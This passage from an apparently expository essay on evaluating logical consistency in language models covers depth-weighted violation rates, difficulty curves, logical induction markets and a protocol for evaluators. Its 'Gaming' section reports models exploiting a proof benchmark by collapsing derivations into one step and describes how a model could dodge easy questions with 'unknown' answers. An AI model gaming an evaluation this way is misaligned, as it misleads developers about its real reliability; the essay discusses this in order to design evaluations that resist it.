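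Scoring a model only on the entailments it recognises requires no formula for difficulty, but it ignores contradictions that involve entailments the model misses. Suppose a weak model recognises 40 of 100 entailments and violates 4 of them, while a strong model recognises all 100 and violates 10. Both have a violation rate of 10%. A model that always answered "it doesn't follow" would have no countable violations. The evaluator therefore has to report the number of entailments the model recognised alongside the rate.

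Results from ProofGrid show how much a comparison can change when only incorrect proofs are scored. Across all 300 proofs, 20% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 19% of GPT-5.2's contained a step that the model itself rejected. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* also computes the Epistemic Stability Index for incorrect proofs alone, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.14 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.38. Undoing the index's logarithm shows that about 73% and 41% of their incorrect proofs contained such a step. This implies that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote fewer incorrect proofs, but a larger share of them contained a mistake it could recognise.

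### A curve instead of a score

An evaluator can avoid choosing weights by reporting the violation rate at each level of difficulty. Model A's rate stays at 10% from one inference step to eight, while model B's rises from 2% to 30%. A developer can see from these rates that A is unreliable on easy inferences and B on hard ones, which a single score would not show.

The curve is also sometimes enough to compare two models without choosing weights. If the weight depends only on difficulty, the weighted violation rate is a weighted average of the points on the curve. So if two models face the same applicable constraints and one has a lower violation rate at every difficulty level, it also has a lower weighted rate under every scheme in the table. The choice of weights can change which model scores better only if the curves cross, as they do for A and B.

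Real curves may well cross, so a ranking of models on easy items may not hold for hard ones. When Thomas and Thomas repeated their rewording test on 100 harder theorems, the two reasoning models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, became the least sensitive to rewording, and the connection between accuracy and stability weakened.

A curve needs more data than a single score. Two violations in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 7%, so even model B's low rate on easy inferences is uncertain. The curve still depends on a measure of difficulty, and if the evaluator sorts the constraints by the wrong measure, each point will mix easy and hard inferences.

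### Traders who compute efficiently

The theory of *logical induction* also treats some failures of logic as excusable, but it applies to probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a market in which an algorithm sets a price between 0 and 1 for each mathematical or logical statement. A bet on a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. The algorithm revises its prices daily, while traders buy and sell at those prices.

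A trader *exploits* the market if its potential losses stay within a fixed limit while its potential gains grow without limit. A good market is one that no efficient trader can exploit. Roughly, a trader is efficient if the computing time it needs each day grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days so far. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this standard. Such an algorithm isn't logically omniscient, because on any given day it can misprice a statement that is hard to settle.

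Suppose the market keeps giving high prices to claims that multiples of 17 are prime. A trader can easily list 17 × 18, 17 × 19, 17 × 20 and so on, and bet against each claim. If the market never corrected its prices, the trader would make unlimited profits. But if it gives the wrong price only to "391 is prime", the trader can profit only once. The standard therefore forbids endless mistakes of a kind that an efficient program can detect, but not every individual mistake.

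Under this standard, difficulty depends on whether an efficient trader can find a pattern to bet on, which may have little to do with the number of steps in a proof. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, their prices must approach 1 as the market reaches them, even if their proofs are extremely long.

An evaluator can't use the standard directly as a score, because it concerns an endless series of prices and allows any finite number of mistakes. In a finite version, the evaluator could compute the largest guaranteed profit for traders with a fixed limit on their reasoning, then raise the limit. Dragonevskiy's traders, who can combine only a few statements at a time, are one way to set such a limit. In the robin example, a trader who can use any three of the verdicts can't guarantee a profit, while a trader who can use all four is guaranteed 1/4 per unit staked. Plotting profit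 against the limit would give a difficulty curve for credences.

### Arbitrary weights and the mix of questions

The most serious objection to weighting is that the evaluator can often choose the winner by choosing the weights. An evaluator can at least measure how much the ranking depends on the weights. *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?* (2026) does this for ratings of positioning, navigation and timing systems, by drawing sets of weights at random and checking how far the ranking changes. It uses equal weights as a reference point but doesn't treat them as correct.

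In the example, suppose the eight-step constraints receive a random share of the total weight, with every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. Model B beats model A if that share is below 2/7, which happens in 29% of draws. Among the draws that favour the one-step constraints, B wins 57%. So evaluators who agree that easy inferences should count for more could still disagree about which model is more consistent.

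Weighting every constraint equally doesn't remove the problem, because including more easy constraints has the same effect as giving each of them more weight. If the test had 180 one-step constraints and 20 eight-step ones, and the models broke the same share of each as before, equal weighting would give B a rate of 4.8%. Thomas and Thomas make a similar point about types of rewording. Claude Sonnet failed on 16.7% of rewordings that changed the order of a comparison, while GPT-4o failed on none. But GPT-4o failed more often than Claude Sonnet (10% against 6–8%) when a rewording replaced a term with its definition. A benchmark's designers therefore influence the ranking when they decide which types to include.

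The mix of easy and hard constraints can also differ between models that take the same test. Suppose a model affirms each premise with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A one-step constraint with two premises applies 81% of the time, but an eight-step one with nine premises applies only 39% of the time. Hard constraints therefore have less influence on the score of a model that rejects more premises. Comparing the models only on constraints that apply to all of them avoids this, though it may leave few hard constraints.

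### Asking about the lines in between

Depth weights also depend on which questions the evaluator asks. As the example of 391 showed, asking about every line of a derivation can turn a long contradiction into a one-step contradiction, so that a violation that counted 1/8 now counts 1.

Suppose the evaluator asks models A and B about every line. Assume each broken derivation contains one such contradiction, which is equally likely at each of the eight steps, and that the model denies every line after it. The later steps then have a premise that the model denies, so their constraints don't apply. Model A breaks 20 of about 865 applicable constraints (2.3%), and model B breaks 32 of about 795 (4.0%). Every constraint takes one step, so weighting by depth has no effect, and A is again the more consistent model.

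Asking a model about every line of a derivation measures how reliably it takes a single step, while asking only about the premises and the conclusion measures whether its conclusions fit its premises when nobody leads it through the derivation. Depth weights make sense only for the second test, so evaluators who use them should decide in advance to leave intermediate answers out of the total.

### Gaming

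Developers can improve a weighted score with the least effort by fixing easy violations. With weights of 1 divided by depth, fixing one violation that takes one step improves the score as much as fixing eight violations that take eight steps each. This is harmless if the model becomes more reliable on easy inferences. But a developer could also train the model on the patterns in the test, or make it answer "unknown" to easy questions. Using new constraints for each test guards against memorised patterns, and publishing the number of "unknown" answers at each depth makes it possible to see whether the model is avoiding easy questions.

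The model's own output is a bad source for the weights, because the model could then change its score by making its derivations look harder. ProofGrid faced a similar problem, and its researchers limited each step to five earlier statements because a model could otherwise derive the conclusion from all the premises in a single step. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reports that OpenAI's models tried this before the limit existed.

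A model can also score well on a test that contains only valid inferences by accepting everything. In ProofGrid's proof-checking task, only 53 of the 300 proofs were faulty, so a model that called every proof correct would have been right 82% of the time. The researchers therefore also reported results for the faulty proofs alone, where GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 84% to 64%. A consistency test can include conclusions that look plausible but contradict the premises, so that a model that accepts everything commits violations at every level of difficulty.

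Evaluators can also game a score. ProofGrid requires them to choose the judgements under test before seeing the judgements those could conflict with, because otherwise they could get any value of the index. They should also set the difficulty weights before seeing those judgements.

### Stakes and ability

Difficulty weights don't reflect how much harm a contradiction could do. With weights of 1 divided by depth, a one-step contradiction about robins counts eight times as much as an eight-step contradiction about a patient's medication. Reporting separate curves for high-stakes and low-stakes questions is clearer than multiplying each difficulty weight by a second weight for the stakes, because a combined score of 5% could come from a few dangerous contradictions or many harmless ones.

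Tests of ability often do the opposite and give more credit for hard questions. Weighting violations by their depth raises model B's rate to 27%, as the last row of the table shows. This is reasonable for measuring how far a model's reasoning can reach, because solving a hard problem is better evidence of that than solving an easy one. It is less suitable for measuring whether a model uses the abilities it has, since a model may fail hard problems only because it lacks the ability to solve them.

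### A protocol for evaluators

An evaluator could combine these ideas in a test with the following steps.

1. **Fix the purpose and the measure of difficulty.** Before collecting any answers, state whether the test is meant to diagnose failures, compare models or assess harm. Choose a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the tested models, and write down any weights or cutoffs.

2. **Write constraints at several levels.** Use about 300 constraints at each of five levels, with similar topics at every level. Easy levels need at least this many, because even zero violations in 300 only show that the true rate is probably below 1%. Where possible, vary the number of premises separately from the difficulty of the derivation.

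3. **Check the constraints.** Use a solver to confirm each entailment and have people check that the English sentences match the formulas. A few errors can change a ranking. Thomas and Thomas found four incorrect rewordings in 129 groups of questions from MathCheck, a published mathematics benchmark, and removing them dropped GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

4. **Collect the verdicts.** Ask about each premise, the conclusion and the negation of the conclusion in separate conversations, and repeat each question five times. In another conversation, show the model the premises and ask whether the conclusion follows. If a constraint needs six different questions on average, this comes to 45,000 short queries per model.

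5. **Separate the possible causes.** Record "unknown" answers apart from denials, and set aside verdicts that change between repetitions. For each remaining violation, note whether the model recognised the entailment when it saw the premises. If it did, remind it of the premises and ask about the conclusion again, to see whether recalling them was the problem.

6. **Report each level.** Give the violation rate with its margin of error, the number of applicable constraints, the accuracy of single answers and the share of entailments the model recognised. Shuffle the answers within each level to estimate how many violations the model's error rate would produce by chance.

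7. **Compare the curves.** Use constraints that apply to every model. If one model has a lower rate at every level, by more than the margin of error, report that it is more consistent on this test. If the curves cross, report where they cross and how large a difference in weight would change the order. With more than two models, draw random weights and give the range of ranks that each model can take.

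8. **Add a single score only if a decision requires one.** Publish it beside the equally weighted rate, and allow for the precision that weighting costs. In the example, dividing by depth makes 200 constraints about as informative as 125 equally weighted ones, because most of the score now depends on the 100 easy constraints.
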